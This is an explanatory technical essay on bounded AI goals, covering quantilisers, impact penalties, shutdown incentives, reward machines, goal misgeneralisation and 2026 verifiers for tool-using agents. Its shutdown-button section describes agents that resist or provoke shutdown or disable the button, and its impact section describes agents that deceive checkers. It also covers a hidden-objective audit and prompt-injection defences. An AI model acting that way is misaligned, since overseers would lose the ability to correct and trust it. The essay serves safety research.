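If a complicated strategy would meet a satisficer's target, a maximiser given the same job would do at least as well. For a satisficer that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be simpler than working out the strategy.

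A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser to meet its target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expectation to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meet the target.

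Sally's trouble comes from judging one move at a time. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss, "refuse the first prize" would already give her nine without rewriting herself. Armstrong took this to show that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies behaves like a maximiser anyway. That is true in the game show, where only the best strategy meets the target, but when several strategies meet it, as with an invoice agent already at 0.99, the satisficer can choose a modest one. The title of Armstrong's post is therefore too strong, because the inequality shows that a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximiser, not that it wants to.

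An agent that has no objection to further work can still be a problem if it looks for an easy way to meet its goal. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also in the online supplement, compares such an agent to a lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. Someone who only wants the job done, and isn't trying to minimise work, may find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

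Armstrong's commenters also discuss restraining the satisficer by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the threshold again. This backfires because the agent can meet the requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, so that no bad news can reach it. For example, an invoice agent at 0.99 would stop reading messages from the archive.

Yudkowsky calls the missing property *mild optimisation*. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops once it judges the result good enough, without pushing any score to its limit. The property should also be *reflectively stable*, meaning the agent would not approve of building a harder optimiser or replacing itself with one. A satisficer approves of other satisficers but may also approve of maximisers.

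The agent's parts must also have limited goals. Soares warns that a system with a limited overall goal may contain a process that minimises memory use as far as it can. The main program could then meet its goal by filing three invoices while this process keeps looking for ways to use less memory.

### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that does choose between acceptable plans. Her *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, works as follows:

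1. Start from a *base distribution* over plans, such as the probability that a human clerk would follow each one.
2. Sort the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep the best fraction *q* of the distribution, for example the top 10%.
4. Pick a plan at random from that part, in proportion to the base probabilities.

Keeping only a tenth of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by ten. In general, keeping a fraction *q* makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm of any kind is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected utility.

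Suppose one clerk in 10,000 would rewrite the archive's software to make sure the invoices stay where they are, and that this plan has the highest probability of success. A maximiser is certain to choose it. A quantiliser chooses it with probability 0.001 when *q* = 0.1 and 0.01 when *q* = 0.01. At *q* = 0.0001, the quantiliser is certain to choose it too.

The rule also limits endless checking. If one clerk in a million would still be checking after a thousand rounds, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so on a given task. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantiliser imitates the better clerks, so it is also unlikely to build one, provided the clerks would hardly ever do so.

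The benefits of quantilization depend on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains the appeal of basing it on human behaviour. People may forget some possible failures when they specify a goal, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves, so the harms they leave out should be ones that people rarely cause. If the distribution is instead uniform over everything the agent could do, no plan counts as bizarre, and the guarantee is only relative to an agent that acts at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses a quantiliser with this uniform distribution, among other decision rules.

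Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a clerk has a 1% chance of taking each. The clerk causes the disaster once in a million runs. If the agent quantilises separately at every step with *q* = 0.1, the probability of each step can rise to 10%, and the disaster can happen up to once in a thousand runs, an increase by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. Quantilising once over whole plans restores the factor of 10, but it requires estimating how likely people are to follow each complete plan.

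*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The draw is probably safe even if nobody can say which apple is rotten. The same work raises the question of how a designer should estimate the error in the utility function or choose an acceptable level of risk. Without those estimates, there is no principled way to set *q*. Yudkowsky worries instead that a quantiliser will tend to fall short of a good outcome if that outcome is very improbable under the base distribution.

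### Charging for side effects

Frame conditions forbid listed changes. An *impact penalty* instead lowers the agent's score according to how much it changes its surroundings, so the broom scores 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it isn't. Pouring the hundredth bucket then lowers the broom's expected score, as long as the penalty counts the wet floor.

The first of two impact measures in Yudkowsky's talk counts how many variables in the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. This works until the agent learns about gravity and realises that moving a bucket slightly shifts every particle the bucket's gravity reaches. Every action then disturbs everything and gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which action is best.

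The second compares the world after action *a* with the world after doing nothing, written Ø, and adds up the distances over all variables:

Impact(*a*) = Σ*ᵢ* ‖*xᵢ*(*a*) − *xᵢ*(Ø)‖

This accounts for the size of changes, but it fails in at least three ways. First, an agent that cures a patient's cancer can lower its impact by making sure the patient still dies, as would have happened without the cure. Similarly, the invoice agent could file an invoice and then block the payment. Second, chaotic systems cause problems. If any action will completely change next year's weather, rearranging the atmosphere adds little to the penalty. Third, the agent may try to make everything look as if it had done nothing, including by deceiving the people who check.

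A better impact measure might avoid these failures, but an impact penalty doesn't address the cause of the endless work. Checking the archive once more changes almost nothing, so it incurs almost no penalty. The penalty also gives the agent a second quantity to optimise, and the agent may put great effort into reducing its impact from 0.0002 to 0.0001. Yudkowsky therefore wants low impact together with mild optimisation and a small goal, so that a flaw in one is less likely to be fatal.

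### Why a stop button doesn't settle it

A person could also switch the agent off. Being switched off early lowers the probability of a full cauldron, so under the original utility function, a broom that understands this has a reason to prevent the shutdown. In the film, the broom's copies keep working after Mickey attacks the broom.

The obvious fix is to assign a utility of 1 to a full cauldron while the button is off and 1 to safe suspension once it is on. This usually still gives the broom a reason to influence the button, because the two outcomes are rarely equally easy to achieve. If the broom expects a utility of 0.99 from filling the cauldron and 0.999 from being suspended, it gains 0.009 by getting someone to press the button. If it expects only 0.9 from being suspended, it gains by keeping people away from the button.

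A correction to the agent's utility function can make its expected utility the same whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, which removes its incentives to cause or prevent a press. Soares reports that the agent then acts as if the probability of anyone pressing the button were zero, so it would approve deleting the code that responds to the button, or build helpers that ignore the button. In 2017 he knew of no method that let operators switch the agent off, gave it no reason to influence their decision, and gave it a reason to keep the button working.

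### Do real agents reason like the broom?

Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt, because few programs calculate expected utilities. Yudkowsky defends it with coherence arguments. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will pay to travel in a circle. He argues that an agent advanced enough to avoid such waste behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and a utility function.

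Coherence arguments support a weaker conclusion than the cauldron argument needs. An agent that files three invoices, checks three times and stops doesn't have circular preferences, and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades. It behaves as if its utility function included a penalty for checking, and coherence doesn't favour the 0/1 function over that one. The cauldron argument shows what happens if someone builds an agent that maximises a 0/1 utility function without such a penalty, but not whether anyone will build one.

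Limited search may also keep an agent from continuing to work after its goal is met. Soares describes a realistic agent as one that looks through some actions and picks one with a relatively high score, since it has no time to evaluate them all. Such an agent might never consider checking its work a thousandth time. But this limit comes from a lack of computing power, and it loosens whenever the search improves.

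Jemal Young objected from experience in a LessWrong post of February 2026. He wrote that current AI models settle for good enough and don't seem to reason about how to minimise their uncertainty. He rejected the suggestion that "be helpful" has no natural stopping point, saying that models trained to be helpful stop without difficulty. One possible reply is that they stop because they lose track of long tasks, and that more capable models with the same values would carry on. If so, as models get better at long tasks, they should check more and stop later on tasks of a fixed size. Young's observation is good evidence about the models he had seen but weak evidence about systems that plan much further ahead.

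Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that a trained model's motivation can be as narrow as closing every bracket in a piece of code, and that having a motivation doesn't imply having a coherent long-term goal. Experiments are needed to find out what training makes agents pursue, but *Can we just make it lazy?*, in the same online supplement, argues that companies won't want AIs that are lazy about meeting users' requests.

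If some AIs have unintended goals that are easy to satisfy, developers could satisfy them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, which developers can easily provide. The proposal isn't meant to work for systems of unlimited capability. It also requires an AI that is satisfied once it has the score, because one that maximises the probability of having the score would check the grader's record again.

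## Training agents on formal task specifications

Trainers shape an agent's behaviour by scoring it, rather than by writing a goal into the agent. A learning program then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A formula that specifies the task can supply the scores, because an automaton can decide whether a finished run satisfies it.

### From a formula to a reward

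*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from numerical feedback. Its standard model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. After each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance. By acting, it has to find a policy with a high expected *return*:

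*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. An *episode* is one attempt, after which the environment resets to its starting state. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current step.

The rule that the manager must approve an invoice before the agent files it violates this condition. With one invoice in the inbox, the state is (1, 0) before and after approval, so filing would earn the same reward with or without approval. The solution is to run the task automaton alongside the inbox and treat the inbox state and the automaton's node as one state. Filing from ((1, 0), new) then leads to "broken" and earns 0, while filing from ((1, 0), approved) leads to "filed" and earns 1.

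Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi proved in 2018 that this works for every formula of LTLf and LDLf, and *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem. If the trainer attaches rewards *r*₁, …, *rₘ* to *m* formulas, there is an equivalent Markov decision process whose states also record the current node of each formula's automaton. After each step, the reward is the sum of the *rᵢ* whose automata are in an accepting node. Every policy for one process has a counterpart for the other that receives the same rewards, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Nobody has to build the combined process in advance, because a program can update the automata while the agent acts.

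If reward is given after every step, an agent with the formula □¬delete ("never delete") earns it repeatedly just by looking at the inbox, because the formula's automaton starts in an accepting node. De Giacomo and colleagues allow for a fact *Done* that becomes true when the episode ends. If the formula includes *Done*, the agent can be rewarded once, at the end.

### Restraining bolts and reward machines

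A restraining bolt, as De Giacomo and colleagues use the term, is a set of formulas with rewards that an outside authority adds to an agent's own reward. The name comes from a Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do. In their example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and earns a reward for each delivery. The authority wants everyone to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. The robot observes locations and objects but not people's ages or what they have already received. The bolt has access to this information, but it gives the robot only the extra rewards and the current states of the automata that track the formulas.

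The robot learns, as far as its sensors allow, which of its actions change the automata's states, so nobody has to write down how the two descriptions of the party relate. If its observations don't let it tell a child from an adult, it finds out about a violation only afterwards.

The bolt doesn't block any action. If the robot gets a reward of 10 for serving a beer and loses a bonus of 1 because doing so breaks the rule, its best policy is to serve the beer. The authority therefore has to scale its rewards to the robot's own, a problem that De Giacomo and colleagues leave aside.

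A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that attaches a reward to each move between nodes. It can therefore reward progress as well as completion. This helps because an agent rewarded only for an approved filing may try thousands of useless actions before it receives any reward. But a bonus for every approval could teach the agent to collect approvals instead of filing.

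*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The trainer gives each node *u* a potential Φ(*u*) and adds γΦ(*u*′) − Φ(*u*) to the reward for moving from *u* to *u*′. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, compute the potentials by working backwards through the machine with a discount factor of its own. With 0.9 for that factor, the single-invoice task gives Φ(approved) = 0.9 and Φ(new) = 0.81. "Filed" and "broken" end the episode and get 0. With γ = 0.99 for the steps of the run, the rewards are:

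| Move | Task reward | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| new → approved | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| approved → filed | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| new → new, by looking | 0 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| new → broken | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The agent now gets feedback starting with its first approval. Over a whole run, the shaping rewards add up to −0.81 whatever the agent does, because the potential added at each step is subtracted at the next. Shaping therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

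### The method in 2026

Early work trained a separate policy for each formula. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri et al., 2026) trains one policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. The method turns a new formula into an automaton and searches it for routes that satisfy the formula. Each step of a route has one condition to bring about and one to avoid. During training, the agent gets random sequences of such steps and earns +1 for completing a sequence and −1 for running into a condition it should avoid. Training also produces an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed on each route, which the method uses to choose one.

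In a simulated warehouse, one task was to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. The policy succeeded in 95% of episodes, compared with 67% and 41% for two earlier methods. In another environment, all green zones vanish once the agent enters a purple one, so the agent has to consider later steps before taking the first. On three tasks that test this, the policy succeeded in 92 to 94% of episodes, compared with 49 to 65% for a method that handles one step at a time. Training sequences had at most two steps, but the policy's success rate stayed high on tasks with up to twelve.

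Jackermeier and colleagues assume a perfect *labelling function*, which returns the facts that hold in each state. In a simulation, a program can read these facts from memory. Parac and Ardon try to get them from images instead. They use a language model to write the reward machine from an English instruction, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to label each image with the facts it shows.

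Writing the machine was easier than labelling. In 114 of 120 runs the result was equivalent to an expert's version, and the other six were malformed. In a robot task that required closing a drawer and a window and locking both, the policy succeeded in 53% of episodes with labels from a vision-language model, against 97% with perfect labels. The model was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer or window. These policies were trained on the experts' machines, so the success rates don't reflect any errors in writing them.

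Parac and Ardon limit the damage from wrong labels by keeping a probability for each node of the machine. Suppose the manager approves an invoice at a given step with probability 0.2, and the labeller reports 90% of real approvals and wrongly reports 5% of the others. If the labeller reports an approval, the probability of being in "approved" is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%. The agent then receives only the change in its expected reward. In the drawer task, treating every label as correct reduced success from 53% to 16%.

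Even with imperfect labels, tracking the steps with a reward machine worked much better than having the vision-language model judge the whole task. When the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, it succeeded in every episode with the reward machine and in 14% of episodes with the single overall judgement. An image of the agent at the blue triangle doesn't show whether it visited the red and green ones first.

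### How much practice is enough

The usual standard for bounding in advance how much practice an agent needs is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The trainer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The amount of practice may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Reinforcement learning with discounted rewards can meet this standard.

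Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that reinforcement learning can provide a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee for an LTL formula in every environment if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "The inbox is empty within 100 steps" is finitary. ◇*empty* (eventually empty) and □*empty* (always empty) aren't, because the inbox may first become empty, or stop being empty, arbitrarily late.

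The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. In the invoice example, these are two offices, each with one waiting invoice and two upload routes, A and B. An attempt by either route leaves the invoice waiting with probability 1 − *p*. In the first office, route A archives the invoice for good with probability *p*, and route B destroys it with probability *p*. In the second office the routes are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which office it is in. The goal is ◇*archived*. Always using the archiving route succeeds with probability 1, and always using the destroying route succeeds with probability 0.

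1. With probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, all of *N* practice attempts leave the invoice waiting. The records from the two offices then look the same.
2. The success probabilities of any policy that keeps trying add up to 1 across the two offices, since swapping the routes swaps archiving and destroying. No policy can therefore come within ε of the best in both offices if ε is below ½.
3. After such a record, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½ in one of the offices. Its overall failure probability there is at least (1 − *p*)ᴺ/2.
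4. Keeping this at or below δ requires *N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

| *p* | Least practice for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 attempts |
| 0.01 | 230 attempts |
| 0.001 | 2,302 attempts |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million attempts |

Both offices have three states and two actions whatever *p* is, so no limit on practice based only on the number of states and actions can hold for every *p*. Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair for every formula that isn't finitary. They also ran published algorithms on the original pair with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001, and the practice needed for a near-best policy rose as *p* fell.

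A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has to archive the invoice within 100 steps and *p* is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability at most 0.0001, so picking the wrong route lowers the chance of success by at most that much. Without a deadline, the same rare event determines whether the agent is certain to succeed or certain to fail.

Agents may still learn such goals, but the theorem shows that without knowledge of the environment, no given amount of training can be guaranteed to be enough.

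### What later work restores

One way around the theorem is to give the learning algorithm more information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adds one input, the *ε-recurrence time*. Under a fixed policy, a run in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states, never leaves it, and keeps revisiting every state in it. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a group twice. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest value over all policies. In the two offices, with *p* = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, it is about 3,000 steps.

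Their algorithm treats any action it has rarely tried as if it led to success, so the agent tries it. The algorithm stops once it has enough data on everything its current policy can reach within the recurrence time. The resulting policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after an amount of practice polynomial in the earlier inputs and the recurrence time.

Someone still has to supply that time. Perez and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit when only the smallest transition probability is known, but the limit can be very loose. For three states and a smallest probability of 0.001, the formula gives about 22 billion steps instead of 3,000.

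Other work does not fix the amount of practice in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates formulas into *long-run average reward*, the limit of the reward per step as the run goes on. It uses average reward because no translation from LTL into discounted rewards keeps the best policies the same in every environment. The translation uses a reward machine that also records which transitions the agent has seen. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent keeps to a pattern of behaviour that, judging by those transitions, satisfies the formula if it continues forever. No policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and the two are equal for the best policies.

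The algorithm maximises the average by solving a series of discounted problems. In round *k* it uses γ = 1 − 1/*k*, allows an error of 1/*k* and accepts a failure probability of 1/*k*². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every successful round produces a best policy, but nobody can tell when that round has been reached.

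Both approaches let the agent start again, but an agent that keeps a real inbox empty has only one run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this case. It covers *absolute liveness* goals, which stay satisfied if any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the start. □◇*empty* is one, since a bad week at the start doesn't affect whether the inbox is empty infinitely often.

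Their guarantee assumes a *communicating* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes the two offices, where a destroyed invoice cannot be recovered. Adding an automaton can also remove this property, because a node like "broken" has no transitions to other nodes, so Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that preserve it.

| Work | What it requires | What it guarantees |
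|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | a finitary formula | a near-best policy after a known amount of practice |
| Perez and colleagues | the recurrence time | a near-best policy after a known amount of practice |
| *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* | finitely many states, all observable | a best policy in the end, at an unknown time |
| Kazemi and colleagues | an absolute liveness goal and a communicating environment | convergence to a best policy without resets |

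### Rewards without memory

The average-reward translation needs a reward machine because rewards that depend only on the current step can't express every formula. The 2024 paper proves this with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps, so every such reward function gives the same score to a car that visits once and then stays on the road forever as to a car that never visits. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 per step after the first visit, and 0 after a second, scores the two cars differently.

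Discounted rewards have a similar limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. For each, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

A small example shows how this can happen. Electricity and telephone invoices arrive in turn, and the agent puts each in archive 1 or archive 2. The company wants all of them in the same archive but doesn't care which. Write *E*₁ and *E*₂ for the total discounted reward from putting every electricity invoice in archive 1 or 2, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ for the telephone invoices. Both acceptable policies should earn the highest possible return *M*:

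*E*₁ + *T*₁ = *M* and *E*₂ + *T*₂ = *M*

Adding the equations and regrouping gives (*E*₁ + *T*₂) + (*E*₂ + *T*₁) = 2*M*. Neither bracket can exceed *M*, so both equal *M*. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to split the invoices between the archives.

An ordinary reward is enough if the state also records which archive the agent used first, so the ordinary reward's limit comes from information missing from the state. A reward machine adds such memory, but only a finite amount. Parac and Ardon note that it can't count without limit, so it can't check that an agent has filed exactly as many invoices as the manager approved if the number of invoices has no maximum.

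### The goal an agent acquires

Even a reward that expresses the task exactly doesn't determine what the agent will do outside training. Suppose the trainers disable "delete" during training. Every run from (3, 0) then keeps *u* + *f* = 3, so *u* = 0 and *f* = 3 become true together. An agent rewarded for an empty inbox (*u* = 0) gets the same rewards as one rewarded for three filings (*f* = 3), and the learning program produces the same policy for both if it uses the same random numbers. If someone later enables "delete", the agent's behaviour can't depend on which of the two formulas the trainers had in mind.

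If *k* possible runs never occur in training, a specification can accept or reject each of them without changing any reward, so 2ᵏ specifications fit the training equally well. With ten such runs, there are 1,024. The goal an agent *acquires* is the specification that predicts its behaviour both in training and on new runs, and it may not be the one its trainers wrote.

Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for touching a coin. In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, so an agent could earn the reward by aiming for either the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end. The agents still jumped over pits and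 avoided enemies, so they had kept their skills but used them for a different goal.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more often. But such levels can be too rare to matter. If the two goals require different behavior in only 0.5% of levels, and training stops once the agent is within 1% of the best average score, an agent that always ignores the coin still passes.

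In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still perform near-optimally on average, but not if its largest shortfall from the best possible score is nearly as small as possible. In their grid worlds, methods that search for levels with a large shortfall were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find the right policy. These methods help only if the level generator can produce a level where the right and wrong goals require different behaviour.

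Training on many formulas also removes such coincidences. An agent that always ran to the right would fail most of the tasks that Jackermeier and colleagues set. Their tests on unseen formulas are therefore some evidence that the policy follows the formula rather than a habit from training. The tests don't show how the policy would behave if something that stayed the same throughout, such as the perfect labels, were to change.

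Researchers have tried to identify a language model's acquired goal directly. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. This included things that only a flawed reward model would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The exercise shows that such an investigation can succeed when there is a distinct goal to find. An ordinary model has no planted goal, so investigators have no known answer to check their result against.

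### Checking a learned policy

If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate exactly how likely a learned policy is to satisfy a formula. It combines the policy, the environment and the automaton into one system, in which the policy has already fixed every choice, and calculates the probability of ending in an accepting node. For example, if the policy has an independent 0.99 probability of getting approval before filing each of three invoices, and never fails in any other way, it completes all three correctly with probability 0.99³, or about 97%.

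Nobody has a complete list of states and probabilities for a robot with continuous sensor readings or a language model in an office, but one can still run the policy many times and count successes. Perez and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent runs are enough to estimate the success rate within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

| Accuracy, with δ = 0.05 | Runs needed |
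|---|---|
| within 10 percentage points | 185 |
| within 5 percentage points | 738 |
| within 1 percentage point | 18,445 |

The formula doesn't depend on the policy's size, so a small table and a very large neural network need the same number of runs. Jackermeier and colleagues tested each trained policy on 512 episodes per task, which by this formula gives an accuracy of about 6 percentage points for a single policy. They trained ten policies with different random seeds to see how much the results varied.

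For a goal without a deadline, each run also has to be long enough to show how it would continue, which again requires something like the recurrence time. The estimate holds only for the conditions of the runs. In CoinRun, agents tested on 18,445 levels with the coin at the right-hand end would have had an excellent success rate, and the tests would not have revealed that they were ignoring the coin.

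## Writing completion conditions for language-model agents

A language model asked to "file the three invoices" reads the request and starts calling software tools, without being retrained for the task. To check its work, someone has to turn the request into a condition outside the model. Three systems from 2026 do this for agents that use tools, but none proves that the agent will finish its task.

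### A final state and a trace

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, define a successful run by two requirements. *Utility* is a condition on the final state of the environment, such as "the archive holds all three invoices". *Conformance* is about the trace, which records every tool call with its arguments and result. Each tool has a contract. A payment tool, for instance, might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. A run conforms if every call meets its tool's precondition and the trace satisfies every policy formula. In this notation, the rule that the manager must approve an invoice before the agent files it becomes:

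∀*c*: file. ∃*c*′: approve. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.invoice = *c*.invoice ∧ *c*′.result = true

For every filing *c* there must be an earlier approval *c*′ of the same invoice. One formula covers any number of invoices, whereas the LTLf version needed a copy for each. The language can also express where a value came from, so a rule can require, for example, that the agent take a refund amount from a reservation it has looked up.

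Soteria has a language model write a plan before any tool runs. The plan is a graph of stages connected by tool calls, with conditions that decide between branches. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks three things:

- every call meets its tool's precondition, given what the earlier calls guarantee;
- the plan can't get stuck at any stage;
- every path to an end satisfies every policy formula.

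In the paper's example, a plan looks up an airline reservation and cancels it if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours. The airline also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. On the path where the plan cancels, the verifier's record contains a cancellation but no such check. The formula is false on that path, so Dafny rejects the plan, and the model can try again up to eight times.

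The model that carries out the plan can depart from it, and if no version of the plan passes verification, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. A monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if it would make a formula false.

The proof shows that the plan obeys the rules, assuming that the contracts describe the tools correctly. It needs no variant, because Soteria rejects plans with cycles. But it doesn't establish utility. The contract for the cancellation procedure guarantees that the reservation is cancelled or, if the rules forbid that, unchanged. To measure whether the user's task succeeded, He and colleagues run the agent and apply the benchmark's own evaluator.

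They tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives the results for the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Finished, no guard | Finished without a violation, no guard | Finished without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

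Soteria recorded no violations with any model. This result is less impressive because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that are used to count violations. The proofs alone prevented far fewer violations. On the airline tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero.

The measured gains in task success vary by model. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based guard, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

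### Requirements from the request and from the manual

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. In CaMeL, a model that sees the user's request but not the untrusted text writes the plan as a short Python program. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state machine and checks that machine before any tool runs.

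Its formulas are written in *computation tree logic* (CTL), which distinguishes what happens on every path from what happens on some path, much as the box and the diamond do. AF A means that A eventually becomes true on every path, and EF A means that A eventually becomes true on at least one path. If a formula is false, the checker returns a path on which it fails, and the model uses that path to repair the plan.

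Some of the formulas are fixed security rules. For the others, a language model reads the request and picks from ten kinds of obligation, such as "call this tool" or "call this tool only after that one". Ordinary code then converts the chosen obligations into CTL. For example, "File the three invoices" could become AF(call_file).

This formula covers the plan's calls but not their effects, because CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes. A plan satisfies it even if the filing system rejects every document. None of the ten kinds can express a count, so a plan that files one invoice and stops also passes.

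Nikolaou and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with no attacks and only the security rules switched on. CaMeLoT permitted 51 plans that did what the user wanted. In another 22 tasks, both CaMeLoT and CaMeL permitted a plan that didn't. Both blocked 17 plans.

There is no count of rule violations comparable to Soteria's. In a separate test, CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately broken, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The formulas drawn from requests and policies accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one in 20 pairs of handwritten plans. The researchers chose those cases to match the ten kinds of obligation, so the result shows that the checking works but doesn't measure how often real requests fit those kinds.

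Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, start from the manuals that companies write for their staff. Their example is a manual for booking business trips. Staff must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class on a short flight only for an urgent reason and if no economy seat is left. Language models translate the manual into LTLf formulas about the order of calls and separate constraints on their arguments. One of the formulas is a duty:

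◇(train booked ∨ flight booked)

"Booked" is true only if the booking tool confirms success, so a failed attempt doesn't count.

In MENTOR, the agent ends a task by calling "done". MENTOR treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their results. It blocks any call that would leave no acceptable ending, including "done" while a duty is unmet, and suggests an allowed call instead. In the main experiments, however, MENTOR accepts "done" after 25 calls even if duties remain unmet. As with the capped loop, this guarantees only that the agent has met its duties or used up its budget.

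Anand and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent gets it right in all five runs. With GPT-5.4-mini, MENTOR raised the success rate from 62% to 77% on IT operations, from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate on retail tasks rose from 23% to 26%, which is well within the margin of error.

In the operations figure, a single run succeeds 82% of the time. If every task had that chance of success, only 37% (0.82⁵) of tasks would succeed on all five runs. In fact, 77% did, and only 85% succeeded at least once. Most tasks either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, so retrying rarely helps.

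| | Soteria | CaMeLoT | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the conditions | policy documents and tool descriptions | the request, plus fixed security rules | a manual, with details from the request |
| When it checks | before the run and before each call | before the run | before each call, including "done" |
| Sign that the work is done | the final state, judged by the benchmark | the plan calls the required tools | the tools report success |
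| Task success | 9% to 90%, depending on model and benchmark | 51 of 97 tasks, with security rules only | 40% to 77% of tasks in all five runs (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Rule violations | none | not counted | not counted separately |

### Obeying every rule without finishing

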